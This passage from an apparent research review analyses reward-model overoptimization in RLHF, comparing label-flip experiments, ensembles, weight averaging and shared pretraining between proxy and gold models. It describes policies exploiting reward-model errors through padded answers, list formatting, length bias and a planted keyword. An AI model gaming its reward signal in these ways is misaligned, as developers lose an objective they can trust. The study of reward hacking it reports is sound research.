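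Variance is not an error rate, because the majority of three is sometimes wrong too. Suppose that every annotation is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. The majority of three is then wrong with probability m, and a fourth annotation differs from it with probability v:

$$m = 3e^2 - 2e^3, \qquad v = e(1-m) + m(1-e)$$

Solving for e gives an error rate of about 20% for the pool and 27% for people. Flipping labels at rate ε raises an error rate from e to e + ε(1 − 2e), so the pool would need a flip rate of about 12% to match people, less than half the rate that Dubois and colleagues used. The appendix also gives the human variance as 0.34, which would lower the required flip rate to 10%. The same model predicts a variance of 0.43 for the pool with 25% flips, which is what Dubois and colleagues measured, so its assumptions can't be far off.

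The last column of the table shows whether the win rate fell. The column before it gives the number of error-free labels that would carry as much information as the 10,000 noisy ones, using the (1 − 2e)² rule for information lost to uniform errors.

| Source of labels | Variance | Implied error rate | Equivalent number of clean labels | Fall in win rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% | 6,900 | No |
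| 13 annotators | 0.26 | 20% | 3,600 | No |
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% | 2,200 | Yes |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | 35% | 900 | Yes |

The amount of noise alone probably does not explain why the win rate fell with human labels. If the run with 17.5% flips used the 13 annotators, as seems likely, its labels had an error rate of about 30%. They were noisier than the human labels, yet the win rate did not visibly fall. This run therefore does not fit the pattern the table might otherwise suggest, in which the win rate starts to fall once the error rate passes some threshold between 20% and 27%. People's errors may do more harm than random flips because they depend on the responses, for example when people habitually favor long answers.

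The 12% figure assumes that all pairs are equally hard. At the other extreme, where the pool agrees perfectly on some pairs and chooses at random on the rest, the flip rate needed to match people would be about 15%. That is still below the 17.5% that caused no visible fall.

Random noise at the human level may still make quality fall. The simulator's best evidence for this is the appendix condition that uses a single GPT-4 prompt and flips 25% of its labels. The model predicts a variance of 0.38 for this condition, close to the 0.35 for people. Dubois and colleagues thought they saw quality fall there, but this is a tentative reading of one curve.

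### Coste and colleagues' reproduction of the gold-model experiment

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and added label flips. The policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies were Pythia models with 7 million to 1.3 billion. The gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm team had trained on human preferences. It scored two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and Coste and colleagues trained proxies on the resulting labels, either unchanged or with 25% flipped. In each condition they trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. They mainly studied combining the five, but they also optimized against each one separately.

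They give two reasons for adding noise. The first, in the main text, is that human annotators often disagree on about 25% of pairs. The second, in an appendix caption, is "to highlight overoptimization", which they had found difficult to observe under best-of-n even at n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Going that far took about 700 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. With flipped labels, the gold scores followed the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found, in which larger proxies and larger datasets led to less overoptimization.

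Even with clean labels, some of the five 44-million-parameter proxies overoptimized under best-of-n and others did not, although all five were trained on identical data. Validation loss did not predict which ones would, and the proxy with the highest loss was among those that did not overoptimize. This variation is a reason to be careful with AlpacaFarm's comparison of flip rates, where each curve comes from one reward model. With a different random seed, the 17.5% curve might have fallen or the 25% curve might not have.

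PPO moved the policies much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did. With flipped labels and a single proxy, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, but this penalty also reduced performance considerably.

If flips only waste data, 46,000 labels with a quarter reversed should be about as useful as 11,500 clean ones, or fewer if many pairs are lopsided. Coste and colleagues' experiments allow this comparison because they trained the 44-million-parameter proxies on different amounts of data, once with clean labels and once with 25% flips. They used the results to show that ensembles help at every dataset size, but did not calculate how many clean labels would match a noisy dataset. Smaller datasets and flipped labels both made overoptimization worse, which supports the prediction only weakly because almost any account of noise would predict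 the same.

The five proxies' disagreement about the same response is a better clue. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores was much higher from the start. When PPO optimized their average score, the variance grew by a factor of about 2.5 with flipped labels and nearly 3 with clean ones. So the flips raised the starting level of error, but optimization multiplied it by a similar factor in both cases. This is roughly what one would expect if flipping labels had the same effect as using a smaller dataset. But disagreement doesn't fully measure the damage, because all five proxies learned from the same flipped labels and may share some mistakes.

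The stated reason for choosing 25% confuses disagreement with error, since 25% disagreement implies a flip rate of only about 15%. A 25% flip rate is still plausible, because Coste and colleagues cite agreement rates of 60% to 75%, which correspond to flip rates of 28% down to 15%. The AlpacaFarm crowdworkers, with an error rate of 27%, would agree with each other on only about 61% of pairs. A 25% flip rate is therefore about right for those crowdworkers but too high for the summarization or InstructGPT labelers.

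The same 25% flip rate also produced different amounts of noise in the two experiments. Coste and colleagues flipped labels from a perfectly consistent gold model, so 25% of their labels were wrong by that model's standard. Dubois and colleagues flipped labels from annotators who were already inconsistent, which brought the error rate to about 35%.

Later work has mostly used label noise to test remedies. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), Yang, Ding and colleagues train a reward model to keep its ability to generate text while it learns to score responses. They report that this method reduces overoptimization and is robust to label noise. They expect it to help most when labels are wrong or scarce, which fits the idea that noise and scarcity cause similar problems. When they tested scarcity, the best version of the method raised accuracy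 on an unfamiliar set of comparisons by 8.4 points with 40,000 training pairs and by 6.4 points with 400,000.

### What flips do to a reward model

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) looked more closely at what a reward model learns from flipped labels. The data came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons with 160,800 training pairs. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels, left the test labels unchanged, and trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) as reward models. The table gives the loss of accuracy for DeBERTa and the correlation between a response's score and its length.

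| Flip rate | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.15 |

Accuracy hardly changes at first, as theory predicts for a dataset this large. Even at a 30% flip rate, 160,800 labels are as informative as about 26,000 unflipped ones. The AlpacaFarm reward models started with only 10,000 pairs, so they could lose much less information before accuracy fell. AlpacaFarm and Wu's experiment therefore differ in dataset size as well as noise.

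Accuracy also understates how much flipped labels change a model's rankings. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels flipped ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained without flips, but its accuracy was less than one point lower. Many of the changes cancel out in the accuracy score because the noisy model gets some pairs right that the other gets wrong. Some of these differences would occur with a new random seed alone.

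The condition without flips already had label noise because its labels came from people. Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on this dataset and infers a noise level of 10% to 15%, which looks too low. If both groups make errors at the same rate, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%. The flips therefore added to substantial human noise, and the table can't show how a reward model changes when human labels replace perfect ones.

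Score margins shrank much faster than accuracy. The preferred response's average lead halved when 16% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. In theory, the lead should halve at 25% for close pairs and at a lower rate for lopsided ones, so Gemma's margins shrank more slowly than predicted. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate noise better, but two models with different architectures are not enough to show this.

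In RL, smaller margins act like a stronger KL penalty, so researchers may need to retune the penalty when they add noise. Dubois and colleagues tuned the penalty separately for each kind of label, choosing 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for the noisier simulated ones. They note that the right value depends partly on the scale of the reward model's scores.

The growing correlation with length suggests how flipped labels could cause a fall as well as a wider gap. If noisy labels make a reward model depend less on a response's content and more on its length, optimization can raise the proxy score by padding the answers. Coste and colleagues saw similar padding when they ran PPO against single proxies. Asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, one policy gave the right name and then repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. They don't separate clean from flipped labels in these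 samples, so they can't say whether noise made the padding worse.

Wu's main text reports that the correlation with length rose from 0.16 with unflipped labels to 0.39 with 50% flips, but these are different statistics. The first is a Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and the second is a Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order. The Pearson correlation at 50% flips was 0.15, slightly lower than with unflipped labels. Wu attributes this to scores being compressed towards zero, but multiplying every score by the same factor leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The moderate rise from 0.16 to 0.29 at a 30% flip rate is a fair comparison.

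Randomly flipping 50% of the labels removes all information about which response is better, so a preference for length that remains can't have come from the labels. It presumably comes from the pretrained model or the way it processes text, and a reward model may default to it when its training data contain little information about response quality.

Proxy and gold reward models are more likely to disagree on unfamiliar responses. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected responses that policies produced during RL and classified a response as unsupported if it contained a token that a model of the reward training data ruled out at that point. They then paired each response with one from the starting policy. The proxy and gold models preferred the same response in 76% of pairs with supported responses,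 but only 58% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. If noisy labels make a proxy rely more on shortcuts such as favoring longer responses, the damage should be greatest on unsupported responses. An ordinary accuracy test contains too few of these to detect it.

Wu also tested how flips affect best-of-n. A Gemma model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, the noisy reward models chose among them, and the reward model trained without flips served as the gold model. The gold score rose by 0.335 with an unflipped proxy but almost not at all with the proxy trained on 50% flips, even though that proxy's own score kept rising. The capture index at 50% was therefore about 1. Wu reports no fall in the gold score below its starting level.

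There are two reasons not to read much into the lack of a fall in gold score. First, best-of-64 reaches a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats, and Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing a fall with clean labels even at much higher divergences. Second, the gold model was trained on the same pairs as the proxies and slightly preferred longer responses, so it would be unlikely to give lower scores to overlong responses chosen by a noisy proxy.

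The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. In another test, Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, which nearly destroyed the reward signal. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. This only appears to contradict the prediction that errors on close pairs do less damage. Wu reversed all the close pairs, so their labels consistently taught the wrong order. When people can barely tell two responses apart, or when an experimenter samples labels from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, at most about half of the labels on close pairs are wrong. Such errors weaken the evidence about close pairs without reversing it. Wu's test is a better guide to what happens when annotators tend to make the same mistake on hard cases.

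The pretrained model may matter as much as the flip rate. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) used RL to train language models on reasoning problems, with some of the correct answers replaced by wrong ones. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, while Llama models did worse once 50% were wrong. After further pretraining on mathematical text and then training on worked solutions, a Llama base model could also learn with 70% of the answers wrong. These experiments had no learned reward model, and the wrong answers were the policy's own most common mistakes rather than random flips. The percentages therefore do not carry over to preference labels, but a flip rate that ruins one pretrained model could plausibly leave another almost unharmed.

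### Whether clean labels hide the fall or flips create it

Dubois and colleagues argue that clean labels hide a real effect. A proxy trained on perfectly consistent labels learns more than it could from the same number of human labels, so optimization can go further before quality falls. An experiment that stops at around n = 1,000 may therefore record only the rise in quality. On this view, the peak in Gao and colleagues' curves comes later than it would in real training, and adding noise corrects this.

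But flips may also create a fall that realistic labels would not. The AlpacaFarm team chose a flip rate that produced a fall and applied it to labels that were already noisy. This left the reward model with about as much information as 900 clean comparisons. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance, though they used different models and data. Uniform flips are also harsh noise, because they reverse obvious choices as often as close ones.

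Label noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for the gold score to fall. Gao and colleagues saw clear falls with no flips, as did Coste and colleagues with some of their proxies. When Wen and colleagues used a gold model trained on unflipped labels, its score hardly fell even for proxies trained on flipped ones. Flips seem to make a fall come earlier or go deeper when the proxy has errors that optimization can exploit. The size of this effect depends on the flip rate, the amount of data and the pretrained model, and the two experiments that show it most clearly used small datasets or heavy noise.

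A fairly small experiment could separate the two effects of noise by comparing proxies trained on 40,000 labels with 25% flips against proxies trained on 10,000 clean labels, with several random seeds for each. If the gold score fell equally for both, noise would act only as a shortage of data. Developers could fix it by collecting more labels, and existing curves for smaller datasets would already describe its effect. If the gold score fell further with the flipped labels, noise would be causing some additional harm, such as making the proxy rely on length. A third set of proxies, trained on sampled labels with the same overall error rate, would show how much of that harm comes from reversing obvious choices, which people seldom do.

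## Ensembles and weight averaging with clean and noisy labels

Combining several reward models into one scorer removes errors that differ from model to model but leaves errors they all make, so an ensemble can help diagnose overoptimization as well as reduce it. If gold score falls when a policy is optimized against single proxies but not against an ensemble, the errors behind the fall were mostly specific to individual proxies. If it still falls with the ensemble, the errors are probably common to all of them. Ensembles have done very well in experiments with randomly flipped labels. They also help with human labels, but in that setting policies still exploit mistakes that every member makes.

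### How much error an average can remove

Suppose that each of k reward models gives a response its gold score plus an error with variance σ², and that any two models' errors have correlation ρ. Each error then behaves like a common part with variance ρσ² plus a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the k scores leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the private part by k, so the error of the average has variance

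$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five models leaves 28% of the variance when the correlation is 0.1 and 84% when it is 0.8. At 0.8, even an unlimited number of models would leave 80%. If the gold variance is 1 and the error variance is 0.5, a single proxy has a capture index of 33%. Averaging five proxies would lower it to 12% at a correlation of 0.1 and 30% at 0.8.

Here σ² includes only deviations from the gold score, so an ensemble also does not remove errors that the proxies share with the gold model.

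Ensemble members trained on the same dataset all learn from the same flipped labels, so averaging them removes only the part of the resulting error that depends on the random seed. If five simple models estimated how often response A beats response B by counting the same votes, they would all get the same answer, so ρ would be 1 and averaging would achieve nothing. Neural networks are different because they can memorize individual labels, and the seed affects which wrong labels a network memorizes and how this changes its scores for other responses. Removing the error that members share would require separately labeled data for each member.

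Disagreement among ensemble members reflects only the errors they don't share, though researchers often use it as a measure of uncertainty. If all five proxies overrate a response by exactly 3 points, they give it the same score, so the measured disagreement is zero.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested how well disagreement among ensemble members predicts error. They fine-tuned every member from one pretrained model, giving each a new random final layer and a different random half of the comparisons. The gold model was a reward model trained on all the available human comparisons, and they trained the ensemble on labels sampled from the gold model's predicted probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement about a pair and error on that pair was at most 0.36. Larger ensembles and larger models raised it modestly. In a separate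 test with human labels, using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspect that members fine-tuned from one pretrained model are too similar for their disagreement to reveal errors.

### Five proxies that differ only in their seeds

Coste and colleagues built their ensembles from the five proxies they had trained on identical data with different seeds. The seed determined only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They compared three ways to combine the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Three invented responses show how these rules differ when λ is 0.5.

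| Gold score | Five proxy scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean less 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.88 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 from all five | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 4 from all five | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

In the top row, one proxy overrates a response so badly that the mean ranks it above a better one, while the two conservative rules rank the pair correctly. No rule helps with the bottom row, where all five proxies make the same mistake.

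This limit matters because best-of-n can draw many samples. Suppose each proxy badly overrates 1% of responses. Among 12,500 samples, the most that Coste and colleagues drew, a single proxy would overrate about 125. If the errors were independent, all five proxies would almost never overrate the same response. But if all five overrated the same 0.1% of responses, the samples would still include about 12 that best-of-n could select.

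With best-of-n and clean labels, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average for single proxies. With 25% of labels flipped, the gain reached about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). The two conservative rules prevented any fall in gold score in both conditions, while the mean did so only with clean labels.

The conservative rules stopped the fall in gold score, so the proxies must have disagreed about many of the responses that caused it. If all five proxies had overrated the same responses to the same degree, the lowest score would have risen with the mean, and the gold score would have fallen under every rule. The fall under random flips therefore came largely from errors that depended on the seed.

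PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced the fall but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of performance, whereas single proxies needed a penalty of 0.2 under flipped labels. The mean did best with a KL penalty of 0.1 when labels were noisy. The variance penalty also kept the policy away from responses that the proxies scored differently. Under flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew by only about 20% during training, far less than when PPO optimized the mean. Ensembles kept their advantage when Coste and colleagues flipped 35% of the labels and when they extended PPO from 3,000 to 10,000 steps.

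### What the larger percentage gain measures

An appendix also compares the policies by counting the prompts on which an ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's. The win rates below are for the mean minus 0.5 times the variance, using proxies with 44 million parameters. The ± figures are standard deviations across the five single proxies.

| Measure | Clean labels | 25% flipped |
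|---|---|---|
| Largest gain in gold score, best-of-n | about 30% | about 75% |
| Win rate, best-of-n | 57.2% ± 0.9 | 58.2% ± 1.0 |
| Win rate, PPO | 60.2% ± 3.4 | 63.0% ± 3.1 |

The percentage gain more than doubles under noise, while the best-of-n win rate rises by one point. Part of the explanation may be that the single proxies score lower under noise, which increases the percentage gain even if the ensemble's lead stays the same. For example, a lead of 0.3 points is a 30% gain when the single proxies score 1.0 and a 75% gain when they score 0.4. The percentages also depend on the score's arbitrary zero point.

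A few very bad responses could also produce this pattern. Suppose noise makes a single proxy choose a terrible response on 3% of prompts, lowering the gold score by 5 points each time, while the ensemble avoids these responses. The single proxy's average gold score falls by 0.15, a large loss if its average was 0.5. The ensemble's win rate rises only from 57.2% to about 58.5%, because it was already winning on more than half of those prompts.

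Win rates seem to reflect little of the fall in gold score. With clean labels, only some of the five single proxies overoptimized, yet the ensemble's win rate against them had a standard deviation of just 0.9 points. With flipped labels, the mean rule won on 57.8% of prompts, almost as many as the variance-penalized rule, even though the mean rule's gold score had fallen from its peak. The average gold score therefore measures overoptimization better here, while the win rate better indicates how often a user would get a better answer.

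So the jump from 30% to 75% probably shows mainly that single proxies do badly under heavy noise. It is weak evidence that ensembles produce much better responses when labels are noisy than when they are clean.

Proxy size mattered more than the noise. With flipped labels and best-of-n, the same rule won on 61.3% of prompts with 7-million-parameter proxies and 73.8% with 1.3-billion-parameter ones. One possible explanation, which these comparisons don't test, is that larger networks memorize more of the wrong labels and each seed memorizes them differently, which would give an ensemble more error to remove.

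### Averaging parameters instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several reward models to make a single model. It is surprising that this works, because two networks trained from scratch can do the same job with their internal units in different orders, and averaging their weights one by one would then mix unrelated units.

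Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model avoids the problem, because each copy keeps the original arrangement and its parameters change only slightly. For such small changes, a network's output varies almost linearly with its parameters, so the averaged model gives roughly the average of the individual scores. Ramé and colleagues checked this by interpolating between the parameters of two fine-tuned reward models. Each interpolated model was at least as accurate as the correspondingly weighted average of the two models' accuracies. To make the copies differ, they varied the data order, the learning rate, the dropout rate (the fraction of units randomly switched off during training) and the checkpoint from which fine-tuning began.

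Weight averaging can only combine models that share pretraining. Gleave and Irving suspect that this shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar.

Ramé and colleagues claim that averaging weights handles noisy labels better than averaging scores. To test this, they swapped 25% of the training labels, trained two reward models and combined them both ways. The weight-averaged model reproduced a few percentage points fewer of the swapped labels than the score average did, and was slightly less accurate on the correctly labeled training pairs. On summaries unlike the training data, it was more accurate than the score average, but all the accuracies were between about 71% and 72%. They call it "far better" on such data, which overstates a gain of less than about one percentage point.

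Their theoretical explanation uses a simplified two-layer model in which each training run learns to use a given feature of the text with probability p. With many runs, averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to p, but averaging parameters gives it a weight proportional to p², because the feature must be present in both layers. A feature that 90% of runs learn therefore gets 4.5 times the weight of one that 20% learn when averaging scores, and about 20 times the weight when averaging parameters. Features that help a network memorize wrong labels tend to be rare across runs, so averaging parameters suppresses them.

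By the same calculation, a feature that every run learns has p = 1 and keeps its full weight after averaging, whether or not it predicts quality well. If all the runs learn that longer summaries are better, the averaged model will prefer longer summaries too, and this preference will count for more relative to the suppressed features. Ramé and colleagues liken consistency across runs to consistency across environments, which other researchers treat as a sign that a feature is causal. The comparison is weak because the runs all learn from the same labels, so they can all learn the same mistake from them.

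### The clean and corrupted WARM runs

Ramé and colleagues trained their reward models on summaries of Reddit posts, with labels from PaLM-L, a large Google language model prompted to reason before choosing. The clean condition used these labels unchanged, and the corrupted condition swapped 25% of them. PaLM-L also judged the final policies, so it was in effect the gold model.

A second judge, the "control reward", also scored each response. It was a reward model built on PaLM-XS, which is larger than the PaLM-XXS proxies and was pretrained separately. It ranked 80.1% of unfamiliar test pairs correctly. When introducing it, Ramé and colleagues give its size, pretraining and accuracy but not the source of its training labels. If those labels also came from PaLM-L, the control reward and the proxies would share some of PaLM-L's mistakes despite their separate pretraining.

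In best-of-n tests with up to 1,000 samples, a weight average of six models beat the best single model by up to about 0.35 in control reward with clean labels and up to about 0.6 with corrupted ones. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gain was larger under noise. Averaging the parameters of two models also beat averaging their scores. The tests included no score ensemble with more than two members because larger ones required too much computing, so the results do not show how a weight average of six compares with a score ensemble of six.

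In RL with clean labels, PaLM-L preferred the policy trained against the weight average to one trained against a single reward model 79.4% of the time. But the control reward still rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, and going from six models to ten delayed it further without raising the peak. The runs with corrupted labels used a stronger KL penalty (0.01 instead of 0.003), so they covered a much smaller range of KL divergence. Comparing the clean and corrupted curves therefore can't isolate the effect of the swapped labels on the collapse.

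### Members with different pretraining

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much error comes from pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of web text each model was trained on. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 learned from the same human comparisons and had nearly equal accuracy on ordinary test pairs.

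The models disagreed far more about responses that one of them had selected. In the best-of-n tests, each reward model selected responses and the others scored them. The table shows a capture index calculated from the published scores, with each group of judges in place of the gold model. It uses the largest n for each task, 64 for summaries and 32 for dialogue.

| Task and proxy size | Capture index, judges with the same pretraining | Capture index, judges with different pretraining |
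|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 6% | 20% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 8% | 26% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 11% | 24% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 8% | 22% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 10% | 21% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 12% | 19% |

Judges that shared the proxy's pretraining measured a gap about 40% to 73% smaller than other judges did. Differences in score scale can't explain this, because every reward model served as both proxy and judge. Even the figures in the right-hand column probably underestimate real overoptimization, since those judges were trained on the same human labels as the proxy.

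The figures also give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between ensemble members' errors. For summaries and 3-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning seeds account for 11 of the 24 percentage points. If the scores are roughly Gaussian, the errors of two models with the same pretraining have a correlation of about 0.53. Averaging five such models leaves 62% of the error variance, while averaging five with different pretraining leaves 20%. These estimates count only errors that judges with different pretraining can detect.

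An ensemble with one pretraining seed should therefore remove a little under half as much error variance as one with five. The measured gains in win rate have a similar ratio. According to a larger T5 reward model, best-of-64 with a single 3-billion-parameter proxy beat the starting policy on 85.3% of prompts. Using the mean score of five proxies with the same pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, a gain of 2.0 points, and using five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%, a gain of 4.7 points.

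RL showed a clearer difference. On the summary task with 770-million-parameter proxies, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 to allow more optimization. The average score from the larger T5 model fell from 1.51 to 1.43 with single proxies and from 1.66 to 1.56 with the mean of five that shared pretraining, but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 with the mean of five that had different pretraining. With the smallest proxies, the score fell for all three kinds of scorer. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, also finds that model size and initialization matter most.

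The simple mean usually did as well as any other rule in these tests, whereas Coste and colleagues needed a conservative rule to keep performance from falling under flipped labels. The lowest score may also be a poor choice because each reward model's zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. If one member scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the lowest score is always that member's, and the ensemble reduces to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term that keeps the scores for each pair close to zero on average. Coste and colleagues describe ordinary training, so some of the disagreement they measured could have come from such offsets.

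### Errors that survive in every ensemble

Policies exploited errors even in ensembles of reward models with different pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found five examples by looking for dramatic changes in the trained policies' responses.

- On the dialogue task, about half of the responses became lists, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data.
- Summaries trained on human preferences doubled in length.
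- These summaries also copied passages from the source that were about twice as long.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy, using a model that checks whether the source supports a claim, became much shorter.
- They also left out most of the numerical details.

The labels explain some of these changes. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy took this preference much too far. Lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so a tendency to overrate them must have come from how the reward models generalized. This error was also less common across the ensemble than the others. Only three of the five members produced policies that wrote lists half the time, but the policy trained on the mean of all five did so too.

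Ensemble members pretrained with different seeds still had the same architecture, source of web text and human labels, so they could err in the same direction when the policy produced outputs unlike their training data. Using members from different model families, as in an ensemble that Wang and colleagues tested, would remove one more similarity, but the members could still learn the same mistakes from the labels.

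The larger T5 model that served as judge in the main evaluation had also trained on the human comparisons, so it could have learned the same patterns as the proxies. When Eisenstein and colleagues replaced it with PaLM-2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, they found more cases in which the win rate fell as KL divergence grew. Ensembles still did better than single proxies, but the T5 judge had made the RL-trained policies look better than they were.

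Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied a more extreme case, in which the preference data favor a bias even though the individual labels are reasonable. They trained a policy so that its better responses often contained an irrelevant keyword and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 compared the responses on helpfulness and harmlessness and showed no preference for the keyword itself. Even so, only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. A reward model trained on these pairs learned to reward the keyword, and after PPO every response contained it.

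Specialized reward models, including weight-averaged ones, did not remove the bias without making responses worse. The theory of weight averaging predicts this, because every training run on such data can learn the keyword. But not all of the bias came from reward model errors. With best-of-n, the bias also grew when Hahm and colleagues used outside reward models that did not favor the keyword, because the best responses tended to contain it.

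### A cure for noise or for overoptimization

The success of ensembles under injected label noise is partly a result of the experiment's design. Random label flips make networks trained with different seeds disagree more, and ensembles average out that disagreement. An ensemble's advantage should therefore grow with the flip rate, even if overoptimization in practice has some other cause.

Ensembles also help when no noise is injected. They outperformed single proxies in Coste and colleagues' experiments with clean labels and in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with human labels. A limited dataset leaves many details of a reward model to chance, and an ensemble reduces the resulting errors just as it reduces those from flipped labels. Ensembles therefore reduce variance from any source, and they prevent overoptimization to the extent that variance causes it.

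For best-of-n in the synthetic setup, variance seems to explain most of the fall. But that setup favors ensembles, because the gold model defines the correct answer and random flips are the only labeling mistakes. Human annotators also have habits, such as favoring longer summaries, and averaging will not remove them because every ensemble member learns them. If flips also make every member rely more on length, as Wu's results suggest they might, averaging will not undo that either.

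A more demanding test would give the proxies systematically wrong labels. An experimenter could reverse 25% of all labels, choosing only pairs where the shorter response is better, so that the errors teach the proxies to favor length. The share of wrong labels would match Coste and colleagues' noisy condition, but an ensemble should help much less. Human errors probably lie between this pattern and random flips, so the 75% gain likely overstates what an ensemble would add with human annotators who are wrong equally often.

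## When proxy and gold share a base model or training data

Mistakes that the proxy and gold models share do not show up in the gold score, and they should be more common when the two models come from the same pretrained model or learn from the same human comparisons. Researchers have still seen the gold score stall or fall in experiments with closely related models, so the relationship does not hide overoptimization completely, but how much it hides is unclear. The most careful study of model families varied the relationship between the policy and the proxy and found that it made almost no difference to overoptimization. That result does not settle how much the relationship between the proxy and the gold model matters.

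### How closely the models are related

Three more papers use the proxy–gold method to test remedies. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) estimates a proxy's uncertainty from its last layer. *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) builds an ensemble whose members share all but their final layer. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to a response if a small change in the proxy would reverse its rating. The table compares these setups with three earlier ones.

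| Experiment | Policy | Proxy | Gold | Preference data in common | Labels for the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3 series | GPT-3 series | GPT-3 series | Only the gold model's labels | Deterministic |
| Coste and colleagues | Pythia | Pythia | LLaMA | Instructions from one dataset | Deterministic, with 0% or 25% flipped |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B or Vicuna 13B | The same pairs, which the gold model relabels | Sampled, then 30% mislabeled |
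| Ahmed and colleagues | OPT 1.3B | OPT 1.3B | OPT 6.7B | Instructions from one dataset | Binary preferences |
| Yang and colleagues | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B or Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | The proxy's pairs are part of the gold model's dataset | Gold preferences, with 0% or 25% flipped |
| Ono and colleagues | Pythia or Qwen2.5 | Same as the policy | Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4.1 Nano | Only the gold model's labels | Gold preferences |

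In most of these experiments, the proxy and gold models are either unrelated or different sizes from one series, with each size pretrained separately on similar text. The exception is Yang and colleagues' larger proxy, which started from Mistral 7B Instruct. Judging by its published name, the gold model did too. Eisenstein and colleagues measured a much smaller gap when the judge shared the proxy's pretrained network than when it shared only the architecture and source of text. Their result therefore applies more directly to the Mistral pair than to the GPT-3, LLaMA or OPT models.

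Even so, overoptimization was easy to see with the Mistral pair. The proxy learned from 20,000 unflipped gold labels. Under best-of-n, its gold score stalled or fell beyond 4 nats (about n = 150), and it gained only about 0.5 points in total. Under PPO, the gold score began to fall early in training. Yang and colleagues trained a second proxy from the same Mistral model while preserving the model's ability to generate text, and this proxy gained about 1.5 points. Both proxies were equally related to the gold model, so that relation cannot explain the threefold difference in gain.

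Coste and colleagues used proxies and a gold model from different families, so shared errors should have been less of a problem. Yet with clean labels they had trouble seeing overoptimization under best-of-n, whereas Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models throughout, saw clear falls in gold score. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of family. But if a shared family were the main thing hiding a fall, Gao and colleagues should have had more trouble seeing one than Coste and colleagues did.

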